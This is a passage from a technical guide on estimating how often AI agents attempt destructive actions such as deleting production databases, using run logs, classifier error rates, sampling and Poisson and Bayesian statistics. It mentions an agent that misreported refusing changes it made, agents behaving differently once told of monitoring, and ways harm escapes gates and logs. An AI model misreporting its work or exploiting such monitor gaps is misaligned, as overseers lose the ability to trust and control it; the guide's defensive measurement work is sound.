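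These are shares of tool calls, and Anthropic had no reliable way to group API calls into sessions. Jobs with many steps therefore take up more of the sample. Suppose a software job takes 40 calls and every other job takes five. If software jobs make up half the calls, they are only one in nine of the jobs.

Anthropic had Claude label each call using its context, including the conversation so far. Claude's labels put 80% of calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as appearing to have a human in the loop in some way. Human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. When staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figures for human involvement as upper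 bounds. A call can also count as having human involvement without a person having approved it.

Of the calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Using this share as the rate of harmful actions would overstate it, because many irreversible actions are intended. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which somebody usually wanted sent. At that rate, the invented company's assumed 8 million tool calls would include 64,000 irreversible ones a year, more than 4,000 times its estimated 15 attempts.

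A harmful call can also look reversible. For example, a command that runs a project's tests can delete live records if the tests are connected to the production database. A label based on the call and its context could easily miss that. Anthropic also could not tell real work from tests of the agent, and it believes many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security evaluations.

### Do systematic failures have a rate?

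One objection to the whole calculation is that systematic failures, such as those caused by software bugs, have no rate. Engineers can treat pump failures as random events with an average rate because pumps wear out. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug produces the same failure every time the program meets the conditions that trigger it, and only then, which is what engineers mean by a systematic failure.

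Even if an agent were completely predictable, the conditions that trigger its failures would still occur with some frequency. Suppose running the tests in one badly configured project always deletes production data. If agents run those tests 20 times a year, the initiating event frequency is 20 per year until somebody fixes the configuration. The rate depends on both the agent and its work, so it would be different at another company.

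Agents also vary on identical tasks. Khurdi's benchmark, AgentRelBench, measured this in 2,128 runs with nine models on 20 tasks. Every run started from a fresh copy of the same database, so comparing the database before and after showed only what that run had changed. The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which adds some randomness to their output, as is usual in deployed systems.

All nine models caused damage at least once on the task that required an approval. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 12 of 16 runs, the highest count Khurdi reports, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32. No combination of model and task in the study produced damage in every run.

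A single clean test is weak evidence of safety. In the development pool (the four models used while designing the tasks), 13 model-task pairs had at least one damaging run out of eight. Of those pairs' 104 runs, 21 caused damage, so a randomly chosen run would show no damage about 80% of the time. For Opus on the approval task, an auditor would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%.

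The result from the three held-out models, which Khurdi did not use in the design work, is less certain. Only five pairs caused damage, and a single run would miss it 57.5% of the time on average. He had decided beforehand that a proper test needed at least eight pairs, so he reports the 57.5% without claiming that it confirms the 80%. Weighting each pair by its number of damaging runs lowers the held-out figure to 49.4%. The 80% figure also has a weakness, because Khurdi tuned the tasks using models from the development pool.

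More capable models caused damage on fewer tasks. The smallest model caused damage on seven of the 20 tasks, while the four most capable models each did so on one. The models also differ in family and training, so capability may not be the reason.

None of these percentages can be used as the invented company's attempt rate. Khurdi designed 16 of the 20 tasks to cause damage in some runs and not others, because tasks that were always safe or always harmful could not have tested his question. Ordinary work may be very different. Five damaging pairs are also too few to rule out tasks that fail every time. They are statistically compatible with up to 45% of damaging pairs failing every time.

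Failures do recur in other benchmarks. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), agents carry out aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. When the model GLM-5.1 missed a goal or broke a safety constraint, it did the same in at least one of two other runs 71.3% of the time. If every such item had the same chance of failing again, that chance would be about 46% per run. But a mixture of items that always fail and items that rarely fail would fit the result equally well, and the paper states that its statistic cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

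*SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.10 on an expense task in all three runs, while other models varied widely. The paper interprets the repeated score as a deterministic failure. Three identical scores are weak evidence for this, and a low score does not necessarily mean the agent caused damage. Still, some agent failures are probably close to systematic, and their frequency depends heavily on how often the triggering task comes up.

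### When events share a cause

The objection is more persuasive about independence. A simple model of random failures assumes that one attempt does not make another more likely. Thousands of an agent's sessions may share a model, standing instructions and sometimes a prompt, so a flaw in any of these can produce many attempts. The resulting counts vary more than counts of independent events at a constant rate would, which statisticians call overdispersion.

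Khurdi measured this clustering with an intraclass correlation. It is 0 if every model-task pair has the same chance of damage, and 1 if each pair either always causes damage or never does. It was 0.212 across the 100 pairs outside the development pool. At that value, a standard formula implies that 16 runs of one pair give about as much information about the average rate as four runs, each of a different pair. Khurdi detected no clustering among the 13 damaging pairs in the development pool, but may have missed it with so few pairs.

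Suppose that all four database-maintenance attempts at the invented company came from one scheduled job with the vague instruction "tidy up old data". The job runs 1,000 times a year, and reviewers read 400 of those sessions. The job's rate is then 1 attempt per 100 sessions, while the other 3,600 reviewed database sessions contain no attempts. The estimate for the stratum is still 10 attempts a year, but it now depends on one prompt. Rewriting that prompt could remove nearly all of those attempts, and copying the job to a second team could add another 10 a year.

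A new model could shift the rates in all three strata at once, and more sessions from the old model would do little to reduce that uncertainty. The record of each attempt should therefore include the model version, the standing instructions and the job that started the session, so that the company can tell whether four attempts shared a single cause or had separate ones.

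## Counting attempts in run logs

The six attempts in the invented company's table came from a review of 52,000 sessions. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 2,600 hours, so most companies will want software to narrow the search before people read any sessions. The software will miss some attempts and flag a lot of harmless work. When attempts are this rare, either error can distort the count badly.

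### What to record

A reviewer can apply the four-part definition only if the log shows what a call would have done, which datastore it would have affected and what the user asked for. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a log into inputs (everything the agent receives before it acts), execution (the loop of calls and results) and outputs (the final answer and any grading of it). They warn that the inputs can be hard to reconstruct afterwards because they come from the task, the software around the model and the model's provider.

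For the invented company, these fields would be enough:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| The user's messages, word for word | Deciding whether anyone authorised the deletion |
| Each tool call as the agent issued it, with the contents of any script it runs | Judging blocked calls and commands inside files |
| The server, datastore and credentials behind the call | Telling a production datastore from a test copy |
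| Each gate's decision, and who or what made it | Finding blocked attempts and grouping retries |
| The time and effect of each call | Placing any damage before or after a block |
| The parent session of each sub-agent | Tracing an instruction back to the user |
| The detector's score and notes, and the session's chance of being read | Correcting the count for misses |

The parent session matters because a sub-agent gets its task from the main agent, in the place where a user's message would normally be. As Anthropic points out, every task then looks fully authorised to the sub-agent. A reviewer who had only the sub-agent's log could easily mistake an unauthorised task for an authorised one.

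A call's effect can also depend on the state of its target. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives the state of the project's files before it classifies a command that could discard unsaved changes.

It is easy to leave the time of any damage out of a run log. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this omission in *AGENT-RISK*, where they tried to predict from old logs how a new gate would change the amount of harm. In their toy example, a monitoring model scores the risk of four calls, numbered 0 to 3, and gives call 2 a score of 0.97. A gate that ends the session at any score above 0.94 would stop the agent there. It would prevent damage at call 3 but would act too late to prevent damage at call 1. A log that records only whether the session caused damage does not show which of these cases occurred.

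One test of this method used 300 runs of an agent working at a command line in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. With the timing of each harmful call, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs that would still cause harm under the gate was 6.4%. Without the timing, it was 15.9%. For a separate log of 1,000 runs, the limits were 5.1% with the timing and 11.1% without it. Collecting more logs that lacked the timing would not have removed the ambiguity.

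In a simulated airline booking system, applying the harm checker to the recorded calls again recovered the missing times for all 1,200 runs. This worked because the calls alone determined the state of the database. Customers also change a live database throughout the day, so the hypothetical company should record the times during each run.

Zhao and colleagues found that they could leave the gate's decisions out of the logs, since anyone can recompute them by applying the fixed threshold to the recorded scores. A company that uses permission prompts has to record developers' decisions because they can't be recomputed.

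### Finding candidates

Command rules are too crude to define an attempt, but they are the easiest way to find sessions worth reading. The company can flag every call that names a production datastore or uses credentials for one. If the log records connections, the rules can also flag a test run connected to the production database.

Comparing the system before and after a session catches damage that the rules miss, but it doesn't catch blocked attempts. In production, the analyst also has to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. An audit trail, if the datastore has one, makes this easier by listing deletions by account.

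Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods. Their checker read each command and then looked for changes to the files. A command containing a variable (a placeholder filled in when the command runs) could escape the first check but be caught by the second. When the file check failed, they recorded the outcome as unknown unless they had already found a violation. In one log of 600 runs, a disk fault left 17 outcomes unknown, so they reported the estimated harm under one gate as 4.3%, or 6.7% if every unknown outcome was harmful.

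A model used as a classifier can also judge whether the user asked for the action, and how well it does depends on what it reads. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls so that the agent's explanations cannot sway the classifier. When Anthropic put them back, the classifier did worse on a test set of real dangerous actions. A version that saw only the tool calls, without even the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. That version might be a good first pass for counting, because a person will check the flags anyway.

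Judging calls one at a time can miss harm that develops over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a long-running model, during limited internal use, failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of trajectories, the full records of what an agent did in each run.

The categories on the classifier's form also matter. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The model that graded the conversations recorded a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220, and 114 of those notes described a mishandled confirmation or a wrong shopping cart. But it could only score intent, brand voice and personalization, so it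 marked 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate ignored those scores anyway because it was connected only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The invented company should give its classifier a category for each part of the definition and keep the free-text notes.

Any session that at least one method flags becomes a candidate. Kirgis and colleagues, whose example of a rare event is a coding agent deleting a database, advise analysts to focus on avoiding misses because people can easily remove false positives. This advice is sound as long as there are few enough flagged sessions for people to read.

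### Reading candidates and a sample of the rest

People then read the candidates and apply the written definition. They should also read some unflagged sessions to find attempts the detectors missed. The company should mix the two groups without labels so that the flags don't influence the readers' judgement.

It is worth checking each finding a second time. In a later batch, Zhang and colleagues had a sceptical verifier try to refute every suspected problem, and 85 of 147 held up. Counting all 147 would have made the total 73% higher.

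A plain random sample of unflagged sessions will contain almost no attempts. Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes its solution, which is to sample items with high risk scores more often while giving every item a nonzero chance of selection. Each violation in the sample then counts as one divided by its chance of selection. With this weighting, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

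The invented company could replace its 52,000 readings with 6,000 chosen on this principle:

| Group | Sessions a year | Sessions read | Attempts found | Weight of each | Estimated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by any method | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Unflagged, but ran code with a database connection | 9,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| All others | 190,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
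| Total | 200,000 | 6,000 | 12 | | 14 |

The result is close to the 15 from the larger review. It also suggests that the detectors miss 3 attempts in 14, or 21%, although this depends on a single session. The last group is the weakest part of the estimate, because one attempt found there would have added 95 to the total. A zero there is believable if those sessions only read files and edited text inside the project, but much less so if many of them ran code whose connections nobody logged.

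The same weights apply when the company estimates its detectors' error rates. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking labels against human judgement on a set with similar numbers from each class. At the invented company, 100 flagged and 100 unflagged sessions would contain about one attempt in total, almost certainly in a flagged session, so the detectors would appear to miss no attempts. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing their validation items from the same weighted sample as the estimate.

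### Correcting for the detector's errors

A company that already has a detector may hope to skip the reading and correct the flagged rate by arithmetic. The flags consist of the real attempts that the detector catches and the harmless actions that it mistakes for attempts:

flagged rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

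true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

Anthropic published both error rates for auto mode's classifier in early 2026. The false-positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and the false-negative rate was 17% on 52 real overeager actions. Suppose, as an invented case, that another company runs this classifier on 10,000 calls and it flags 50 of them, or 0.5%:

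(0.005 − 0.004) / (1 − 0.17 − 0.004) = 0.001 / 0.826 ≈ 0.0012

The estimate is about 0.12%, or 12 dangerous calls in 10,000. Of the 50 flags, about 40 would be false and 10 real, and the classifier would have missed two more dangerous calls.

Chance affects both the 50 flags and the 40 or so false positives behind Anthropic's 0.4%. Their difference is 10, with a standard error of about √(50 + 40) ≈ 9.5. The 95% interval for the true rate therefore runs from below zero to about 0.35%, so the company could have had anywhere from 0 to 35 dangerous calls.

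The false-negative rate adds little to this uncertainty, even though it is based on very few cases. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions, so the true false-negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Across that range, the estimate rises only from 0.11% to 0.14%.

The false-positive rate has a much larger effect. Anthropic does not explain how it established that the blocked calls were harmless. If ten of those 40 had been dangerous, the false-positive rate would be 0.3% and the estimate would double to 0.24%. Dobi and colleagues show that the same holds for rare events in general. When the true rate is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false, while missing 10% of attempts lowers the count by only 10%.

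The invented company's rate is far lower, at 15 attempts in 8 million tool calls. The classifier would raise about 32,000 false flags and catch 12 or 13 attempts, so about one flag in 2,600 would be real. To recover the 15 by subtraction, the company would have to know the false-positive rate to within about two in a million, which would require a test set of more than four billion harmless calls. A detector that looks only for deletions of production datastores should do much better than one that looks for every kind of dangerous action, but subtraction would still be a poor way to count 15 events.

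The formula fails when the detector flags nothing, because a flagged rate of zero gives it nothing to correct, however many defects the conversations contain. Zhang and colleagues point this out about their ordering agent.

#### Error rates from another company's work

Anthropic's 17% miss rate has problems beyond its small sample. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out attempts that nobody noticed, which a classifier may well miss too. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the classifier's first stage, a fast filter, and such tuning tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. That filter alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but it flagged 8.5% of real traffic. If false flags were independent, about 97% of 40-call sessions would contain at least one.

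Miss rates also vary with the test. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, and 11% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in an experiment on human approval. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, injected synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

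False-positive rates are no more stable. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector flagged 11.8% of benign sessions but 38.7% of a harder set of benign sessions. When set to catch 80% of attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for each true one if 2% of sessions contained attacks. If 0.1% did, only 0.4% of its alerts were true. At the invented company, database maintenance involves many legitimate deletions, so a detector would probably raise more false alerts there than in code editing.

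*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates on one agent cannot in general be applied to another. It recommends auditing a random sample drawn with known probabilities, and reporting a range of values when the measured error rates do not cover the work in question. The paper does not test this procedure on real agents with live judges, but its advice is consistent with the arithmetic above. Because these attempts are so rare, the company needs people to read a sample of the logs and should use the detector to help choose that sample.

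### Flagged sessions and all sessions

Analysts can misread a published percentage if they don't check which sessions it covers. For its August 2026 post, Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity 7 on the ten-point scale corresponds to deleting rows from a production database. At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

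But Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged all of these sessions for review, and they came only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Multiplying 6.3% by the invented company's 200,000 sessions would therefore give a meaningless estimate of 12,600 seriously harmful sessions a year.

The comparison between the two modes is uncertain for the same reason. Suppose the pipeline flags 1,000 of a million manually approved sessions and 4,000 of a million auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 96 auto mode sessions contain serious harm, so auto mode has the higher rate per session despite the lower percentage of flagged sessions. If the pipeline flags both modes at the same rate, manual approval has the higher rate as well as the higher percentage. Anthropic does not say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The pipeline might also flag a session because an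 attempt was blocked, which would add sessions without harm to the flagged auto mode group. Users also chose their mode and may have based that choice on the work they were doing.

A low false-positive rate per call can produce a much higher rate per session. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 checked calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false denial. False positives alone could therefore account for the figure Anthropic gives for Gusto, a payroll software company, where about 10% of sessions include a denial by the classifier. Anthropic takes this figure as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". The number of checked calls is smaller than the number of tool calls, because auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project without consulting the classifier.

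OpenAI's figures for its own coding agents have a much better denominator because its monitoring covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (2026) reports about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level across tens of millions of trajectories. If the total were 20 million, there would be about one moderate alert for every 20,000 trajectories.

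That is still a rate of alerts, which could be higher or lower than the rate of attempts. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from people deliberately testing the system, and the count leaves out any attempts the monitor missed. The monitor did flag everything that employees had reported on their own, but this is a weak test because people had already noticed those cases, as with Anthropic's 52 actions. The lack of alerts at the highest level is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have recognised such a case. OpenAI's alerts also cover conduct such as disguising commands or trying to upload files to the public internet, so they are not a count of destructive actions.

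### What the log does not show

Gates affect which attempts appear in the log. If auto mode stops an agent after repeated denials while it is still searching for a production password, the agent never reaches the deletion it might have tried next. The log then contains no deletion attempt, and the count could rise if the company later relaxed the gate on passwords.

Zhao and colleagues therefore advise recording under the most permissive gate that is still safe, then working out which calls a stricter gate would have stopped. Companies can do this in a test environment, though few would loosen their production safeguards to get a better count.

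A log made without gates does not record what an agent does after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues recorded 7,200 sandbox runs with no gate and tried to predict how often runs would cause harm under gates that refuse a risky call and let the agent try again. The stricter of two such gates would have refused a call in 41% of runs. From the log alone, they could say only that between 10.0% and 45.1% of runs would cause harm. The lower figure assumes that the agent does nothing harmful after a refusal.

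To narrow the range, the researchers restored saved copies of the sandbox at each refusal and let the agent continue from there. This gave a prediction of 15.8%, compared with 16.5% in live runs with the gate. Treating each refusal as the end of the attempt would have missed about two-fifths of the harm. The percentages do not transfer to other settings, because the agents used open-weight models from a single family and harm was far more common than anyone should expect in ordinary work. But the invented company should not assume that a new filter ends an attempt by blocking the first try.

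Telling an agent about a gate can also change its behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned the gate in the agent's instructions, the share of runs that the gate stopped rose by 7 percentage points. The frequency therefore needs to be estimated again even if only one sentence about monitoring is added to the instructions.

The agent's own account cannot fill these gaps, as Khurdi found with the model that reported refusing changes it had made. A session's log also may not show the damage. For example, an agent could schedule a job that deletes old data a week later, after the session has ended. The company can look for such cases by trying to match every deletion in its datastores' audit trails to a session or an approved request, and it should investigate any deletion that matches neither.

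## Estimating a rate from few or no events

The invented company's estimate of 15 attempts a year comes from only six attempts in the logs. None of them was in code editing, which accounts for 85% of the company's sessions. With a different random sample, reviewers might have found three attempts or ten. The analyst therefore needs a range for each stratum, and also a usable figure for any stratum with a count of zero, because few people would believe its true rate is zero.

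### The Poisson distribution and exact intervals

If attempts happen independently of one another and at a constant rate, the number in a sample follows a Poisson distribution. Let r be the rate per session and n the number of sessions read. The expected number of attempts is m = r × n, and the probability of finding exactly k attempts is

P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ / k!

When m is 2, for example, reviewers would find nothing 14% of the time and five or more attempts 5% of the time.

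The analyst has to work backwards from the count to the rates that could plausibly have produced it. Reviewers found two attempts in 8,000 infrastructure sessions. If the expected count m were 7.22, they would find two or fewer only 2.5% of the time, so 7.22 is the upper limit. If m were 0.24, they would find two or more only 2.5% of the time, so 0.24 is the lower limit. Dividing both limits by the 8,000 sessions read and multiplying by the 20,000 sessions in a year gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 18 attempts a year. For database maintenance, with four attempts in 4,000 sessions, the limits on m are 1.09 and 10.24, which give an interval of 2.7 to 26 attempts a year.

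Statisticians call these intervals exact because they use the Poisson probabilities themselves. A common shortcut takes the count plus or minus twice its square root. For a count of two, this gives a lower limit below zero, which is impossible, and an upper limit of 4.8, which is far too low. A spreadsheet can calculate the exact limits from the chi-squared distribution. The upper limit on m is half the 97.5th percentile of the distribution with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom, and the lower limit is half the 2.5th percentile of the distribution with 2k degrees of freedom.

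### The rule of three

With no attempts in the sample, the lower limit is zero and only the upper limit needs calculating. The probability of finding nothing is e⁻ʳⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

r × n = −ln(0.05) = 2.996

so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three.

For the 40,000 code-editing sessions, the limit is 3/40,000, or one attempt in 13,300 sessions. At that rate, the company's 170,000 code-editing sessions a year would produce about 13 attempts, nearly as many as the 15 estimated for the other two strata combined. The limit also equals the company's original average rate per session across all its work, so 40,000 clean sessions are not enough to rule out that code editing is as risky as an average session. To bring the limit down to one attempt a year, reviewers would have to read 510,000 clean sessions, or three years of the company's code editing.

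The rule assumes that reviewers drew the sessions at random and recognised every attempt in them. If they miss one attempt in five, the 40,000 sessions count as only 32,000, and the limit rises to 16 a year.

Tests before release are usually far smaller. An agent that makes no attempt in 300 test runs could still have a rate of 1 in 100, which would mean 2,000 attempts a year over the company's 200,000 sessions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that developers of language models should expect behaviour they never saw in testing to become prominent once enough people use the model.

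When n is very small, the rule of three overstates the upper limit. For the five damaging model-task pairs among Khurdi's held-out models, the rule would give an upper limit of 3/5, or 60%, on the share that fail every time. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Across all 60 pairs in the same pool, including those without damage, the rule gives 5% and the exact limit is 4.9%.

### Adding a prior

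For code editing, entering zero in the formula drops the stratum from the calculation, and entering 13 treats the worst plausible rate as the expected one, so neither is a good value. Nuclear risk analysts commonly use Bayesian estimation to solve the same problem for reactor components that have never failed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on the subject is NUREG/CR-6823. Idaho National Laboratory's *Other Documents* lists it among the references for the methods behind the laboratory's updates on reactor operating experience.

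A Bayesian analyst begins with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible rate is before the data come in. For Poisson counts the usual choice is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and is proportional to rᵃ⁻¹ × e⁻ᵇʳ. The probability of finding k attempts in n sessions is proportional to rᵏ × e⁻ⁿʳ. Multiplying the two gives

rᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ × e⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁾ʳ

which is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n in place of b. Its mean is the new estimate of the rate:

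estimated rate = (a + k) / (b + n)

The prior therefore works like extra data, as if the analyst had already seen a attempts in b sessions.

An analyst who knows nothing about the rate can use the Jeffreys prior, which sets a to 0.5 and b to 0. Its appeal is consistency. The analyst reaches the same conclusion by working with attempts per session or with sessions per attempt, which isn't true of a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. The estimate becomes (k + 0.5)/n, and for the invented company it gives:

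| Stratum | Attempts found | Simple estimate per year | Jeffreys estimate per year | 95% limits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code editing | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | Up to 13 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 5 | 6.3 | 0.6 to 18 |
| Database maintenance | 4 | 10 | 11.3 | 2.7 to 26 |
| Total | 6 | 15 | 19.6 | |

The calculation for code editing is 170,000 × 0.5/40,000 = 2.1. From here on, the company's estimate is 19.6 attempts a year.

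The choice of prior matters most where there are no events. A flat prior (a = 1) adds a whole attempt instead of half. That doubles the estimate for code editing to 4.3 but raises the estimate for database maintenance only from 11.3 to 12.5. Setting *a* close to zero lowers the estimates to nearly zero for code editing and 10 for database maintenance. The company's data are not enough to determine which estimate for code editing is right, so an analyst who reports 2.1 should also report the limit of 13.

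The half attempt also makes the total depend on how finely the analyst divides the work. Suppose the company splits code editing into ten equal teams, each with 4,000 clean sessions. The Jeffreys estimate for each team is 2.1 attempts a year, so code editing now contributes 21 a year, although reviewers have still found no attempts. This is another reason to keep the number of strata small and to estimate a stratum as a whole before dividing it.

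### Borrowing a starting value

A company that has not read any logs needs another source for a starting value. LOPA's generic tables have no values for agents, but they give a conventional value of 0.01 errors per opportunity for a trained, unstressed person following a routine procedure.

Human reliability analysis offers finer values. Its methods start with a nominal error probability for a type of task and adjust it for the conditions in which someone does the task. In THERP, which dates from the 1960s, the analyst divides a job into steps that a person gets right or wrong, then looks up a probability and adjustments for each step. HEART starts from a general description of the task and multiplies the probability to account for "error-producing conditions". One such condition, having no obvious way to reverse a mistake, can multiply the probability by up to 8.

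SPAR-H, a simpler method written for nuclear plants, has a nominal probability of 0.01 for working out what is wrong and 0.001 for carrying out an action. If the action is highly complex, the analyst multiplies by 5, and if the written procedure is poor, by another 5:

0.001 × 5 × 5 = 0.025

So a person would make an error on about one such action in 40.

There is a reasonable case for using such values for agents. Agents use the same tools as people and make some of the same mistakes, such as running the right command on the wrong server. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which language-model agents, particularly GPT-4, closely matched human behaviour in matters of trust. This is weak support, because trusting a partner is very different from deleting a datastore. The values are also high compared with the invented company's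 rates, so a company that adopts them is more likely to buy a safeguard it doesn't need than to omit one it needs.

However, the human error probabilities transfer badly to agents. Applying 0.01 to each database session predicts 100 attempts a year, about nine times the company's estimate for those sessions. Applying it to each code-editing session predicts 1,700, about 800 times the corresponding estimate. No single correction factor would fix both predictions. The 0.01 figure is the probability that a human gets a step wrong in any way, and very few wrong steps in code editing would delete a production datastore. It is also a probability per opportunity, and nobody has established what counts as one opportunity in an agent's session.

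The adjustments have a similar problem. Most of these methods adjust for fatigue and stress, which mean little for a program. Vague requests, blocked paths and planted instructions do affect agents but have no published multipliers. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), which proposes simulating whole teams of operators with language models, criticises the established methods even for human operators. It objects that they treat workload and time pressure as fixed multipliers, when in a real event these change and influence one another, and that they analyse one operator at a time. The second limitation would matter for agents too, because thousands of sessions can share the same flaw, while a plant's operators at least have different habits.

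Adjusting a base rate for conditions is more useful than the specific values estimated for humans. A company can estimate its own multipliers by comparing sessions with and without a condition, such as a failed login shortly before the agent's next action. The 2025 review describes analysts combining THERP with Bayesian modelling, and it suggests using AI to update error probabilities as conditions change.

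A starting value can also serve as a prior, so that it loses influence as data arrive. Nuclear analysts often set a to 0.5 and b to 0.5 divided by the starting value, which makes the prior's mean equal to the starting value. For a starting value of 0.01 per session, b is 50 sessions. After 40,000 code-editing sessions with no attempts, the estimate is 170,000 × 0.5/40,050 = 2.1 attempts a year, the same as with the Jeffreys prior, even though the starting value was far too high.

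A starting value that is too low is much harder to correct. Suppose a vendor claims that its agent makes one attempt in a million sessions, and the company uses this as its prior for database maintenance. Now b is 500,000 sessions. After reviewers find four attempts in 4,000 sessions, the estimate is 10,000 × 4.5/504,000, or 0.09 attempts a year, compared with 11.3 from the logs. At the claimed rate, reviewers should have expected 0.004 attempts in those sessions. An analyst who sees such a conflict should discard the prior instead of averaging it with the evidence.

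### When attempts cluster

All the intervals so far assume independent attempts at a constant rate. When attempts share causes, the counts are overdispersed and the intervals are too narrow.

A simple correction uses the dispersion factor, the variance of the counts divided by their mean, which is 1 for a Poisson distribution. Six attempts are too few to estimate this factor, but the company could estimate it from a more common event, such as any command the filter blocks. If the weekly number of blocked commands averages 10 with a variance of 20, the dispersion factor is 2, so the analyst divides both the attempts and the sessions by 2 before calculating the interval. Four attempts in 4,000 sessions then count as two in 2,000. The estimate for database maintenance stays the same, but its interval widens from 2.7–26 to 1.2–36 attempts a year. The upper limit for code editing doubles to about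 26.

This correction assumes that destructive attempts cluster as much as the more common event does, but there are too few destructive attempts to check this. Published values are also hard to use, because Khurdi's measure of clustering ranged from 0 to 0.306 depending on which model-task pairs he included.

Clustering by model version has a larger effect on a forecast. Suppose all 40,000 clean code-editing sessions used one version, and the next version will have a different rate. If rates vary across versions according to an exponential distribution (many low and a few high), the probability that a single version produces no attempts is 1/(1 + m), where m is the expected number of attempts in the sample, averaged over all versions. Setting this probability to 5% gives m = 19 instead of 3, which raises the limit on the average rate across versions from 13 attempts a year to 81. Reading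 another 40,000 clean sessions from the same version would halve both limits, but the limit across versions would still be about six times the limit for that version, because the company would still have observed only one version.

#### Sharing information between strata

A hierarchical model treats the strata's rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with the rates. In the simplest version, the common distribution is a gamma, and it takes the place of the prior. Suppose that fitting it to the company's three strata gives a equal to 0.5 and a mean rate of one attempt in 2,400 sessions, so that b is 1,200 sessions. The estimates become:

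code editing: 170,000 × 0.5/41,200 = 2.1 per year

infrastructure: 20,000 × 2.5/9,200 = 5.4 per year

database maintenance: 10,000 × 4.5/5,200 = 8.7 per year

The rate estimate for code editing hardly changes, because its 40,000 sessions outweigh the 1,200 from the prior. Database maintenance has the fewest sessions and the highest rate, so its estimate moves furthest towards the others.

The shared distribution helps most with a new kind of work. Suppose the company starts using agents for data migration, and reviewers find no attempts in the first 300 sessions. The Jeffreys estimate from those sessions alone is 0.5/300, or one attempt in 600 sessions. With the shared distribution, the estimate is 0.5/1,500, or one in 3,000.

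That lower figure is credible only if data migration resembles the other strata. The model assumes that the analyst has no reason beforehand to expect one stratum to be riskier than another, but here the analyst does. Three strata are also too few to estimate a distribution well, and many other values of a and b would fit the same six attempts about equally well. The method is better suited to a dozen teams that do the same kind of work, or to a series of model versions. The company therefore keeps its estimate of 19.6.

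### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

The methods above record only whether each session contained an attempt. Tasks on which an agent behaved well once can still differ in risk, since it might misbehave on one in a thousand repetitions of one task and almost never on another. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast behaviour that never appeared in an ordinary test.

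One method is to measure the elicitation probability of every prompt in a test set, then look at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger. A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that a model shows a given behaviour in response to it. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 is usually riskier than the riskiest in 100, and the growth tends to follow a pattern.

To find the pattern, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

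score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reason to expect that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that produces such a line.

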